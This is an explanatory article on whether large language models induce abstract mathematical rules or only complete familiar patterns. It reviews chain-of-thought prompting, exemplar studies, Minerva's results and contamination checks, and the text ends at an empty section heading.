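# Whether large transformer models can find abstract mathematical patterns and induce reasoning rules from examples

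## What would count as finding a pattern or inducing a rule?

Since 2022, the best large language models have solved mathematical problems that take several steps. Two Google papers from that year, one by Wei and colleagues on worked examples with written-out reasoning and one by Lewkowycz and colleagues on a model named Minerva, started a dispute about what such solutions show. A model can reach a correct answer through abstraction or through pattern completion. Abstraction means representing the structure of a problem so that the same method applies to new names, numbers or symbols. In pattern completion, the problem resembles text from the model's training, and the usual continuation of that text happens to be right.

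Everyone in the dispute accepts that the models' answers are often correct, but they disagree about how the models reach them. In Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what models do as "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that his company's model reasons as a human would. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) is closer to Bubeck's view. It accepts the comparison of language models to parrots for early systems but rejects it for recent ones. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, says the question matters in practice because people can trust a system on the next problem only if it got the last one right for the right reason.

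### How a language model learns

Most of today's leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) determine the output. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions, so the numbers for "it" can come to include information about the noun "it" refers to. The network then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

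In pre-training, developers set the network's weights by running it over a large collection of text, with billions or trillions of examples according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At each position, they compare the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the network gave that token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p = 1 and grows as p shrinks. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty. If the text contains "17 + 25 = 42", the network can lower its penalty by storing that string or by learning a way to add, because the penalty depends only on the probability and not on how the network produced it. Storing sums stops helping once there are more of them than the network has room for, which is one reason to expect some general methods to form.

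The resulting base model continues text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and a reward strengthens the tendencies that led to good ones. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer automatically. Reasoning models come mostly from this kind of training. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, intermediate text in which it may split the problem into steps, try an approach and backtrack. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it reinforces faulty steps as much as sound ones when that answer is right.

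Unlike all of this training, in-context learning does not change the weights. A user puts a few exemplars (worked examples) into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and adds a new case for the model to complete. For example, given "chien: dog, chat: cat, cheval:", the model should write "horse". *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes two loops, a view it traces to research on OpenAI's GPT-3. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks. In the inner loop, the trained network adapts its internal state, but not its weights, to the exemplars in the prompt.

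### Applying, recognising and inducing a rule

The French example is task recognition, in which the exemplars point to a rule the model already has. It looks like learning, but the model had learned both languages in training and only had to recognize that the user wanted translations. In rule induction, the model must work out a general rule from particular cases, when nobody has stated the rule and training did not supply it. Applying a given rule is deduction. If a user explains that a ⊕ b means the sum of a and b, doubled, and asks for 3 ⊕ 4, the answer must be 14. An inference from examples to a rule, however, is only ever probable. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) draws this contrast between deduction and induction.

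*MatheMagic* (2025) points out that a model that sees only examples has to infer the rule and then apply it, so a wrong answer may come from either step. *MatheMagic* tests models on altered arithmetic in two versions, one with examples alone and one with the rule written out. Comparing the results helps separate a failure to find the rule from a failure to apply it.

Distinguishing recognition from induction takes a more elaborate test. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They reason that a model that only recognises the task is unaffected by which label is paired with which review. In one version of their test they therefore assigned the labels at random. A model that still sorts new reviews correctly must have recognised the task from the reviews and the words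 "positive" and "negative". In another version they replaced the labels with arbitrary characters, assigned them afresh for each prompt and removed any wording that hinted at the task, so that only the pairings showed what each label meant. They concede that success even here could be an advanced form of recognition, because the model may know the difference between praise and complaint from training, recognise it in the examples and attach the new labels to it.

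That worry has a theoretical basis. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that, in a simplified setting where training covers a fixed number of tasks, the best strategy for the training objective is to treat every new prompt as one of those tasks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the resulting behaviour retrieval, meaning that the task comes from training even if the particular examples are new. A large language model's training covers more tasks than anyone can list, so a tester can seldom be certain that a rule is absent from it.

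A few worked examples of ordinary school mathematics can test recognition and application, but we learn very little about induction from them. Percentages and linear equations appeared many times in the model's training data, and the examples show which method the user wants and how to lay out the answer. Worked examples begin to test induction when the tester has invented the rule, or has altered a familiar one so that the familiar version gives wrong answers.

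### Why examples never fix a rule

Even with an invented rule, no finite set of examples determines what the rule is. For example, the series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if the rule is to double each number, but with 14 if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. The second rule also arises in geometry. OEIS's *A014206*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 as the largest numbers of regions into which one to five circles can divide a plane. Each new circle can cross every earlier one at two points, so the crossings cut the nth circle into 2(n − 1) arcs, and each arc splits an existing region in two. MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles* gives the total as n² − n + 2.

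A fourth example does not settle it either. Suppose the next number is 16. Doubling then predicts 32, but spheres dividing space give 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30, by a general formula in the same OEIS entry. In fact any number at all can follow 2, 4, 8. The expression n² − n + 2 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) yields 2, 4 and 8 whatever the value of c, because the last term vanishes at n = 1, 2 and 3. The fourth number is 14 + 6c, and c is free. (Setting c = 1/3 gives the numbers for spheres.)

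The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald found to be green so far is therefore also grue. These emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colors for the first emerald found after that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his answer, which was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions. Another common answer is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest rule that fits. Both answers rely on something besides the examples. If Goodman is right, ordinary induction relies partly on familiar concepts, so a model that continues 2, 4,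 8 with 16 because doubling is common in its training text may still have induced a rule.

The same problem arises when a tester tries to work out which rule a model is following, because a test score fits more than one rule. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes Saul Kripke's example of quaddition, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The record of somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57 fits both functions, although 68 + 57 is 125 by addition and 5 by quaddition.

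In real tests, models sometimes propose rules that fit the examples but differ from the intended rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles made of small coloured grids and asked them to write down the rule behind the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as digits, proposed finding the least frequent values, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and happens to produce the right output, but it depends on digits that the designers had assigned to colours arbitrarily. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour code, and removing the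 first two. This rule also fits the demonstrations, but it produces a wrong grid. Such rules are called shortcuts because they fit the given examples through an accidental feature and fail on other cases of the same concept. Beger and colleagues do not call them incorrect, since they are valid descriptions of the examples even though they miss what the designers had in mind.

### Performance and competence

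Cognitive scientists distinguish a subject's performance on a test from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence in a way that can apply to machines, as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student is anxious.

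Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, is the closest thing to cheating for a language model. It is hard to rule out because tests circulate widely online and, as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a paraphrased test item can escape checks that look for matching text. They also doubt that a test validated on people measures the same thing in a machine, since the validation rests on assumptions about how people solve it.

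A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. It may get the answer format wrong, or the tester may allow it too little text for intermediate work. Millière and Rathkopf add that the network may contain a general method for the task alongside memorised answers that interfere with it. Such explanations need evidence of their own, because anyone can defend a favoured theory by inventing obstacles after the fact. Testers should remove the suspected obstacle and test again; if the failures persist, the case for a hidden ability weakens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the error of reading human traits into a model's output too easily anthropomorphism, and uses the primatologist Frans de Waal's word anthropodenial for the opposite error of dismissing an ability because it does not take a recognisably human form.

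Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general a method is. An algorithm that adds any two numbers counts as competence at addition even if no human adds that way, but a table of memorised sums does not, because it is useless for any sum outside the table. Many methods fall between these two. A network might have a template that accepts any names but only one order of sentences, or a way of carrying digits that works for five-digit numbers but fails at eight. It might also use a general method on some problems and memory on others. Abstraction and pattern completion are therefore the ends of a range, and the useful question about a model is how far a problem can change before its method stops working.

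### What each test can show

The mildest change replaces a problem's names and numbers but keeps its structure. A model that solves the altered versions as reliably as the originals is not just recalling published answers. It may still be putting new values into a template, which is some abstraction, though perhaps not much. A lower score on the altered versions suggests that the model relies on familiar wording, provided the new numbers have not made the arithmetic harder.

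Longer problems are harder for a solver that relies on a template. The school method for addition works for numbers of any length, while a stored table covers only the sums it contains. But longer problems also give more chances for error. A solver that knows the method perfectly but has a random 1 percent chance of error at each step will complete a hundred-step problem without error only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Scores can therefore fall on long problems even when the solver fully knows the method, so the tester has to look at how fast they fall and what kinds of mistakes appear.

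Hidden-rule tasks, in which the tester invents a rule and shows only examples of it, come closest to measuring induction. But as with the series 2, 4, 8, a right answer may come from a different rule that also fits the examples. Testers can add cases for which the competing rules give different answers. They can also have the model state its rule, as Beger and colleagues did, but the stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, so somebody has to check the stated rule against the answer.

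Researchers can also look inside the network. In probing, they train a small separate program to read some property, such as the running total in a sum, from the network's internal values. The program may succeed even if the network does not use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and recovering the word from the ripples. Activation patching gives stronger evidence. Researchers copy internal values from one run of the model into another, and if the output changes as they predicted, those values help cause the output. They can sometimes use this method to identify a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out a computation. Such a finding is established only for the task and model studied, and outsiders cannot study the strongest commercial models this way because the companies do not release their weights.

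If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it cannot have copied the proof from its training text, and if a computer has checked the proof, its correctness is not in doubt. The model may still have recombined known techniques, as human mathematicians also do, and we cannot tell from a published success how many attempts failed. The result also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and may do. A harness can generate many candidate proofs and discard the ones that fail a check.

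Transfer to another domain is in principle the most direct test of abstraction, because an abstract structure should carry over to new content. Someone who understands proportion from recipes can use it to read a map. But training text covers nearly every subject, and a model may have learned each one separately, so equal scores in two subjects do not show that it uses the same ability in both. Failures are also hard to interpret. A program can check answers in mathematics, but a subject such as ethics may have no agreed rules for a model to find, so a poor result there may reflect the lack of agreed rules as much as the model's limitations.

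## What did chain-of-thought prompting show?

By 2022, putting a few examples before a new question was already a common way to use a language model, but it worked poorly on problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed only the answers in the examples. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The answer in a standard prompt is 11, while the answer in a chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps, that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard example, but after the worked one it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

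Wei and colleagues wrote eight such exemplars by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. The fifth set was multiple choice and had its own four exemplars. The team tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2.

Chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that typically take three or four steps. PaLM 540B, with 540 billion weights, solved 17.9 percent of them after standard examples and 56.9 percent after examples that included chains of thought. The previous best was 55 percent, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers. Codex rose from 19.7 to 63.1 percent. PaLM 540B gained nothing on one-step problems because it already scored 94.1 percent. Small models did not benefit either. The 8-billion-weight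 PaLM went from 4.9 to 4.1 percent on GSM8K, and small models generally wrote chains that were fluent but illogical.

Chain-of-thought prompting also helped with some commonsense questions. PaLM 540B's accuracy at judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible rose from 80.5 to 95.4 percent, but its accuracy on a broader set of commonsense questions rose by less than two percentage points.

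### Why the written steps helped

Wei and colleagues tested three of the possible explanations for these gains by changing what the model wrote before or after its answer. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 6.5 percent with standard prompting and 14.3 percent with chain-of-thought prompting.

Writing down the right equation did not fully explain the benefit of a chain of thought, since the model scored 5.4 percent when the exemplars contained an equation and no words. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25 percent more in the second, and the model must find his total. With equations only, it wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total. On an easier set of problems, equations alone gave about half the benefit, presumably because a one-step question translates directly into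 an equation.

Chain-of-thought prompting might also help because the network does more computation with every token it writes, whatever the text says. Wei and colleagues tested this by having the model write a row of dots before answering, one for each character of the equation. The model scored 6.4 percent, so extra tokens alone were not enough in these models, although later researchers trained models that do benefit from filler. The test is a little weak, because an equation is much shorter than a chain of thought in words, so the dots allowed less extra computation.

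Finally, the steps have to come before the answer, so that the network can use them when it writes the answer. If the worked exemplars helped only by bringing up relevant knowledge, the steps should also help when they come after the answer. The model scored 6.1 percent with the answer first, which rules this out as the main explanation.

The exact wording of the chains mattered less. Two other team members wrote their own chains for the same questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent with them. But results on some tasks depended more on the prompt. Two team members failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. A failure with one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

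Wei and colleagues also read some of LaMDA's chains. Of 50 that ended in a correct answer, all but one or two were logically sound (the paper's main text and appendix give different counts). In the clearest exception, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. The model worked out that each group had 12 penguins, then gave the correct answer of 12 without subtracting the two groups from 36. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46 percent were nearly right, with a slip in calculation or a missing step, and 54 percent had serious errors of understanding or coherence. The sound chains suggest that the model wasn't just guessing, at least on problems where the answer is a number. The team warns that bad reasoning is much more likely to produce a right answer when the question is multiple choice or yes-or-no. Readers also cannot tell from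 a sound chain whether the network relied on every step in it.

### Last letters and coin flips

The paper's best evidence that a model can apply a rule to new cases comes from two artificial tasks. In last-letter concatenation, the model must join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The worked examples in the prompt for the coin task show how to find the answer by counting the flips and noting whether the number is odd or even.

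The exemplars all used two-word names or coin problems with two people. On new cases of the same length, PaLM 540B with chains of thought solved nearly every problem. Wei and colleagues then tested names of three and four words, and coins with three and four possible flips. Standard prompting failed at these lengths. With chains of thought, PaLM 540B solved 94.8 percent of the problems with three-word names and 63.0 percent of those with four-word names. On the longer coin problems, large models also did better with chains of thought than with standard prompting, though not as well as on the short ones.

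A model that had only stored a template for two words could not have got most of the three-word names right, so something in its method extended to new lengths. But the method itself worked less well on longer names, since accuracy fell more at four words than random slips would explain. If the model made independent errors at the same rate for each word, a score of 94.8 percent on three words would imply about 93 percent on four (0.948^(4/3) ≈ 0.93), but it scored 63 percent.

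Later tests used longer problems. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that chain-of-thought prompting got 31.8 percent of twelve-word lists right, and only 38.4 percent with a better set of eight exemplars. A prompt that built up the answer from shorter lists reached 74.0 percent. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, made longer versions of both tasks and found that GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model, also generalized poorly. In a planning task where the model had to stack blocks from a table into a tower, GPT-4 solved 3.8 percent of problems without exemplars and 59.3 percent with exemplars written for exactly this kind of problem, but accuracy dropped quickly once the towers were taller than those in the exemplars. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn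 a general procedure from the prompt.

Wei and colleagues called these toy tasks because the examples already contained a perfect solution structure and the model only had to repeat the steps with new symbols. They also left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

The last-letter question tells the model to take the last letters and join them, and the coin question depends on a fact about coins that the model knew from training. Neither task requires the model to work out an unstated rule from examples. Success therefore shows that the model can apply a rule to new symbols and somewhat longer inputs, which is a form of abstraction, but it is not evidence of rule induction.

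### Did the exemplars teach a method or cue one?

The model may not have learned even the procedure from the exemplars. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed them and put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer. After the model had written its reasoning, they used a second prompt to get the final answer. With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, an easier set. Using eight exemplars with chains of thought instead gave 48.7 and 93.0 percent, so the sentence alone produced about four fifths of that improvement on each set.

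Prompting a model to write out the steps, without exemplars, also worked on the artificial tasks. On names of four words, it raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 0.2 to 57.6 percent. That is not far below the 63.0 percent that PaLM 540B reached after two-word exemplars, although the models differ. So a model could already do much of the four-word task when prompted to write out the steps, without having to extend a procedure from two-word exemplars.

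An opening sentence had to call for reasoning to improve accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen openings on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5 percent accuracy, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8 percent and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 percent, both about the same as no opening.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested prompts whose worked examples contained invalid reasoning. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid chain adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. Given eight invalid chains, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 48.5 percent with valid chains and 15.4 percent with only answers. The invalid chains therefore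 preserved nearly three quarters of the gain that valid chains gave over answers alone. When the model's answers were right, the reasoning it wrote was almost always valid. If it had learned how to reason from the examples, the invalid chains should have caused a much larger drop in performance.

Other changes did much more damage. When the chain for Leah's chocolates was about the length of Patricia's hair, with unrelated numbers, the score fell to 11.0 percent, and the model often wrote chains that had nothing to do with the question. When Wang and colleagues scrambled the order of the steps, it fell to 23.1. The model seems to have taken from the exemplars that it should write connected steps about the question, and to have supplied the arithmetic itself. (Seven of the eight invalid exemplars did still end in the correct answer, so they were not misleading in every respect.)

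| Prompt given to text-davinci-002 | GSM8K score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, direct answer | 10.4 | Kojima and colleagues |
| Eight exemplars, answers only | 15.6 | Kojima and colleagues |
| No exemplars, "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | Kojima and colleagues |
| Eight exemplars, valid chains | 48.7 | Kojima and colleagues |
| Eight exemplars, invalid chains | 39.5 | Wang and colleagues |
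| Eight exemplars, irrelevant chains | 11.0 | Wang and colleagues |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar result for simpler tasks in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models sixteen exemplars of classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across six models and 26 datasets, performance usually fell by no more than 5 points. It fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most cases, when they replaced the texts in the exemplars with unrelated sentences. The exemplars helped mainly by showing what the texts looked like, which labels were possible and how to lay out an answer. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning a task means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

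That conclusion is too strong for in-context learning in general. Random labels, as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, can only test whether a model recognizes a task. To test whether it can learn one, researchers have to change the labels consistently, which *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) calls label flipping. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped pairs of labels, such as "protest" and "rally", in examples taken from political texts and left the texts unchanged. The models' predictions moved towards the swapped labels, so the pairing of texts with labels influenced them.

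But prior associations were still strong. When Mishra and colleagues gave no examples and attached the written definitions to different labels, Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions in only 10.75 percent of the protest reports and kept to the original labels in 55.80 percent.

For school arithmetic, the evidence favors cueing. The models of 2022 could already produce most of the reasoning, and the exemplars prompted them to write it out. But all of these problems resembled training material, so the experiments cannot show whether a model could learn an unfamiliar method from exemplars. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for tests on tasks where models have less prior knowledge.

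Needing a cue to work in steps does not show that a model is only completing patterns, just as a pupil who needs a reminder to show their work may still understand the method. Kojima and colleagues argue that because the same sentence helped with problems about arithmetic, letters, coins and dates, the models had probably acquired a general ability to work in steps rather than just recalling answers. That is plausible, but they also point out that little was public about the models' training data. The models could have learned a separate routine for each kind of problem, with the same sentence triggering all of them.

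### What exemplars do for newer models

Invalid reasoning in the exemplars mattered even less as models improved. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the GSM8K score of text-davinci-003, the successor to the model in the table, by only 3 points. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that it barely changed the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested Wei and colleagues' original exemplars on newer open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The stronger models generally did as well or better with no exemplars, just an instruction to reason step by step. Exemplars had seemed to help on GSM8K before Cheng and colleagues corrected the standard scoring program, which took the last number in the output as the answer. Models without exemplars often put their answer in a box, as the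 prompt had asked, and could write other numbers after it, which the program would then score instead. Replacing half of the exemplars' text with "XXX" hardly affected the largest Qwen2.5 model. Older and weaker models such as Llama 2 7B still gained from exemplars, which may be why exemplars helped so much in 2022.

Exemplars changed many of Llama 3.1 8B's individual answers on GSM8K, even though its accuracy was almost the same with and without them. In a figure from Cheng and colleagues, 91 of the model's errors occurred in both conditions, 92 only without exemplars, and 91 only with them. These counts cast doubt on their inference that strong models largely ignore exemplars.

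Exemplars can worsen the performance of reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes models that copied intermediate steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from an exemplar whose wording resembled the question, which is a clear case of pattern completion. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test that alters everyday situations in absurd ways, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100 percent without exemplars and between 88 and 98 percent with them.

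Exemplars can still make a large difference to the scores of base models, which have had only pre-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that longer worked examples generally raised base models' scores on a set of competition problems. It omitted exemplars on harder problems because they can limit how long a model reasons, and some base models can occasionally solve such problems without them.

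### From a prompt to a training method

If writing out steps improves a model's reasoning, developers can train it to do so without being asked. Google's Flan-PaLM, an early example, was fine-tuned on chains of thought for arithmetic. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 63.8 percent on GSM8K when prompted with valid exemplars, 64.4 with invalid ones and 64.5 with irrelevant ones. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method from o1 to the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. R1-Zero still learned to check and reconsider its own steps, although its chains were hard to read and mixed languages.

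Fine-tuning on worked solutions remains an effective shortcut, even when the solutions are wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model fine-tuned on long chains with wrong final answers was only 3.2 percent less accurate than one fine-tuned on correct chains. Shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy much more. As with the exemplars in a prompt, logical connections between the steps mattered more than a correct final answer.

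## What did Minerva show about mathematics?

Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt, whereas Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained the model further in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took PaLM in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and continued its training on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, about half from web pages and half from papers on the arXiv preprint server. They kept the mathematical notation when cleaning the web pages, so the training text contained whole formulas. The training task was still to predict the next token. The resulting models, named Minerva, had no calculator or other software, so they had to do all arithmetic in their own text.

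The main test was MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is 7). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave 20 problems to six university students. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40 percent in an hour, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90 percent. The best language model solved 6.9 percent of the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 weights to reach 40 percent, and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

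Professional forecasters also underestimated the progress. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that they expected a best score of 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022. Minerva's score, published on the day the forecast fell due, was 50.3 percent.

### Majority voting and the scores

That figure depends on majority voting. A model can choose its tokens partly at random, so it can write many different solutions to the same problem. The tester collects a number of them (64 per MATH problem for the largest Minerva) and submits the most common final answer. This works because wrong solutions tend to scatter over many answers, while right ones agree. If 30 percent of a model's solutions are right and no single wrong answer appears in more than 5 percent of them, the vote is almost always right. But if 40 percent give the same wrong answer, the vote is usually wrong. The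 tester doesn't need to know the right answer to hold the vote, and voting doesn't improve the individual solutions.

| Model | MATH (%) | OCWCourses (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | 6.9 | – | 74.4 |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8 | 7.1 | 56.5 |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6 | 12.9 | 52.4 |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6 | 17.6 | 58.8 |
| Minerva 540B, majority voting | 50.3 | 30.8 | 78.5 |

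OCWCourses is a set of 272 undergraduate problems that Lewkowycz and colleagues collected from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's free course materials, in subjects such as chemistry, astronomy and differential equations. (PaLM's GSM8K score comes from an earlier paper and differs slightly from Wei and colleagues' 56.9.)

On MATH, the training text mattered more than size. Minerva 62B scored three times as high as PaLM 540B, which has almost nine times as many weights. On GSM8K, whose word problems need little notation, the extra training raised the largest model's score by only 2.3 points. Both sides of the dispute could have predicted these results, since a model trained on so much mathematics might learn general methods or just more solution templates.

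### One solution in detail

In one problem, the variance of the first n natural numbers is 10, the variance of the first m even natural numbers is 16, and the model must find m + n. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which equals the average of the squares minus the square of the mean. For the numbers 1 to n, that is (n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 − (n + 1)²/4, or (n² − 1)/12. Doubling every number multiplies the variance by four, so the first m even numbers have variance (m² − 1)/3.

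Minerva 540B wrote down both formulas without deriving them. It set the first equal to 10 and the second to 16, found n² = 121 and m² = 49, and added 11 and 7 to get the correct answer, 18. The first formula is a textbook fact that the model had probably memorized. The second is less common, and the model may have memorized it too or derived it without showing the step. It also had to match each formula to the right letter and number and solve the equations. A student who remembered the formulas would write much the same thing, so the solution is little evidence of whether the model reasoned or recalled. Douglas (2023) uses it as the opening example in *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture notes for mathematicians and physicists, and says that opinions about such models range from the view that they only rearrange sentences from their training data to the view that they contain sophisticated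 models of the world.

This example is also a success that Lewkowycz and colleagues selected. It comes from an Indian entrance exam for engineering students, and they say that the exam's problems were generally beyond Minerva. Another problem from the exam asks for n when the coefficients of the even powers of x in (1 + x + x² + … + x^(2n))(1 − x + x² − … + x^(2n)) add up to 61. Substituting x = 1 and x = −1 gives 2n + 1 both times, so the coefficients of the odd powers add up to 0, those of the even powers add up to 2n + 1, and n is 30. Minerva also answered 30, but it started from a false formula for the coefficients and reached 2n + 1 by giving that value to an expression that equals 1. Lewkowycz and colleagues present this as a failure despite the correct answer. It looks like pattern completion, in which the model produced the end of a familiar solution without valid steps leading to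 it. However, nobody has shown that the problem was in its training data, and the team checked for memorization only on MATH.

### Had Minerva memorized the answers?

Lewkowycz and colleagues made three such checks, all with the 62B model. First, they took the 100 correctly answered problems with the largest majorities, because a model should be most consistent on answers it has memorized. They searched the mathematical web pages for similar text, read the 250 closest passages, and found none of the 100 problems.

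Minerva's search sensibly started with the most consistent answers, but it compared wording, so it could miss a paraphrase. It also seems to have left out PaLM's original training text. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, later trained an open model on a similar plan and searched its data for runs of 30 words from MATH. They found a match for about 7 percent of the test problems. If Minerva's pages had contained as many, the chance of a random hundred problems having no match would have been less than one in a thousand (0.93^100 ≈ 0.0007). Either Minerva's pages contained fewer of the test problems or its search missed some. Still, having a problem in the training data did not clearly help Llemma. At the hardest level, its 34B model solved 6.08 percent of the problems with a match and 6.39 percent of those without.

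For the second check, Lewkowycz and colleagues rewrote twenty problems that the model had solved. In one of them, Jenny makes twice as many free throws at each practice as at the one before and makes 48 at the fifth, so she made 3 at the first. One version only changed the free throws to three-pointers. Another kept the free throws but had her triple her score each time and make 54 at the third practice. Accuracy on the altered problems was about as likely to rise as to fall. This is good evidence that the model had not simply memorized the answers, because the old answer is wrong once the numbers change. But twenty problems are too few to reveal a modest effect, and a memorized template for this type of problem would still work on both versions.

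Larger rewordings, which appear only in the paper's appendix, lowered accuracy somewhat. In one, a problem about Jenny became a problem about Roger, who serves aces at tennis. Lewkowycz and colleagues do not count the drop as clear evidence of memorization, because they found it hard to keep the difficulty the same. Roger's version, for example, also mentions that he practiced ten times, a number the solver has to ignore. Later researchers ran much bigger tests with altered problems.

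The third check compared Minerva's solutions with MATH's reference solutions. Only 160 of the 5,000 test problems had a very similar solution among Minerva's 256 attempts, and most of these solutions were short. When Lewkowycz and colleagues discarded the most similar solutions and repeated the vote, accuracy hardly changed until they set the similarity limit quite low. So Minerva was not reproducing the reference solutions. It could have memorized other solutions to the same problems, though, and those seem to be more common online. When Azerbayev and colleagues read 100 of the matches in Llemma's data, they found the reference solution once and a different solution with the same answer 49 times.

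Copied solutions are therefore unlikely to explain much of Minerva's score, but none of the checks could show whether Minerva was fitting new numbers into solution templates it had seen many times.

### Where Minerva's methods broke down

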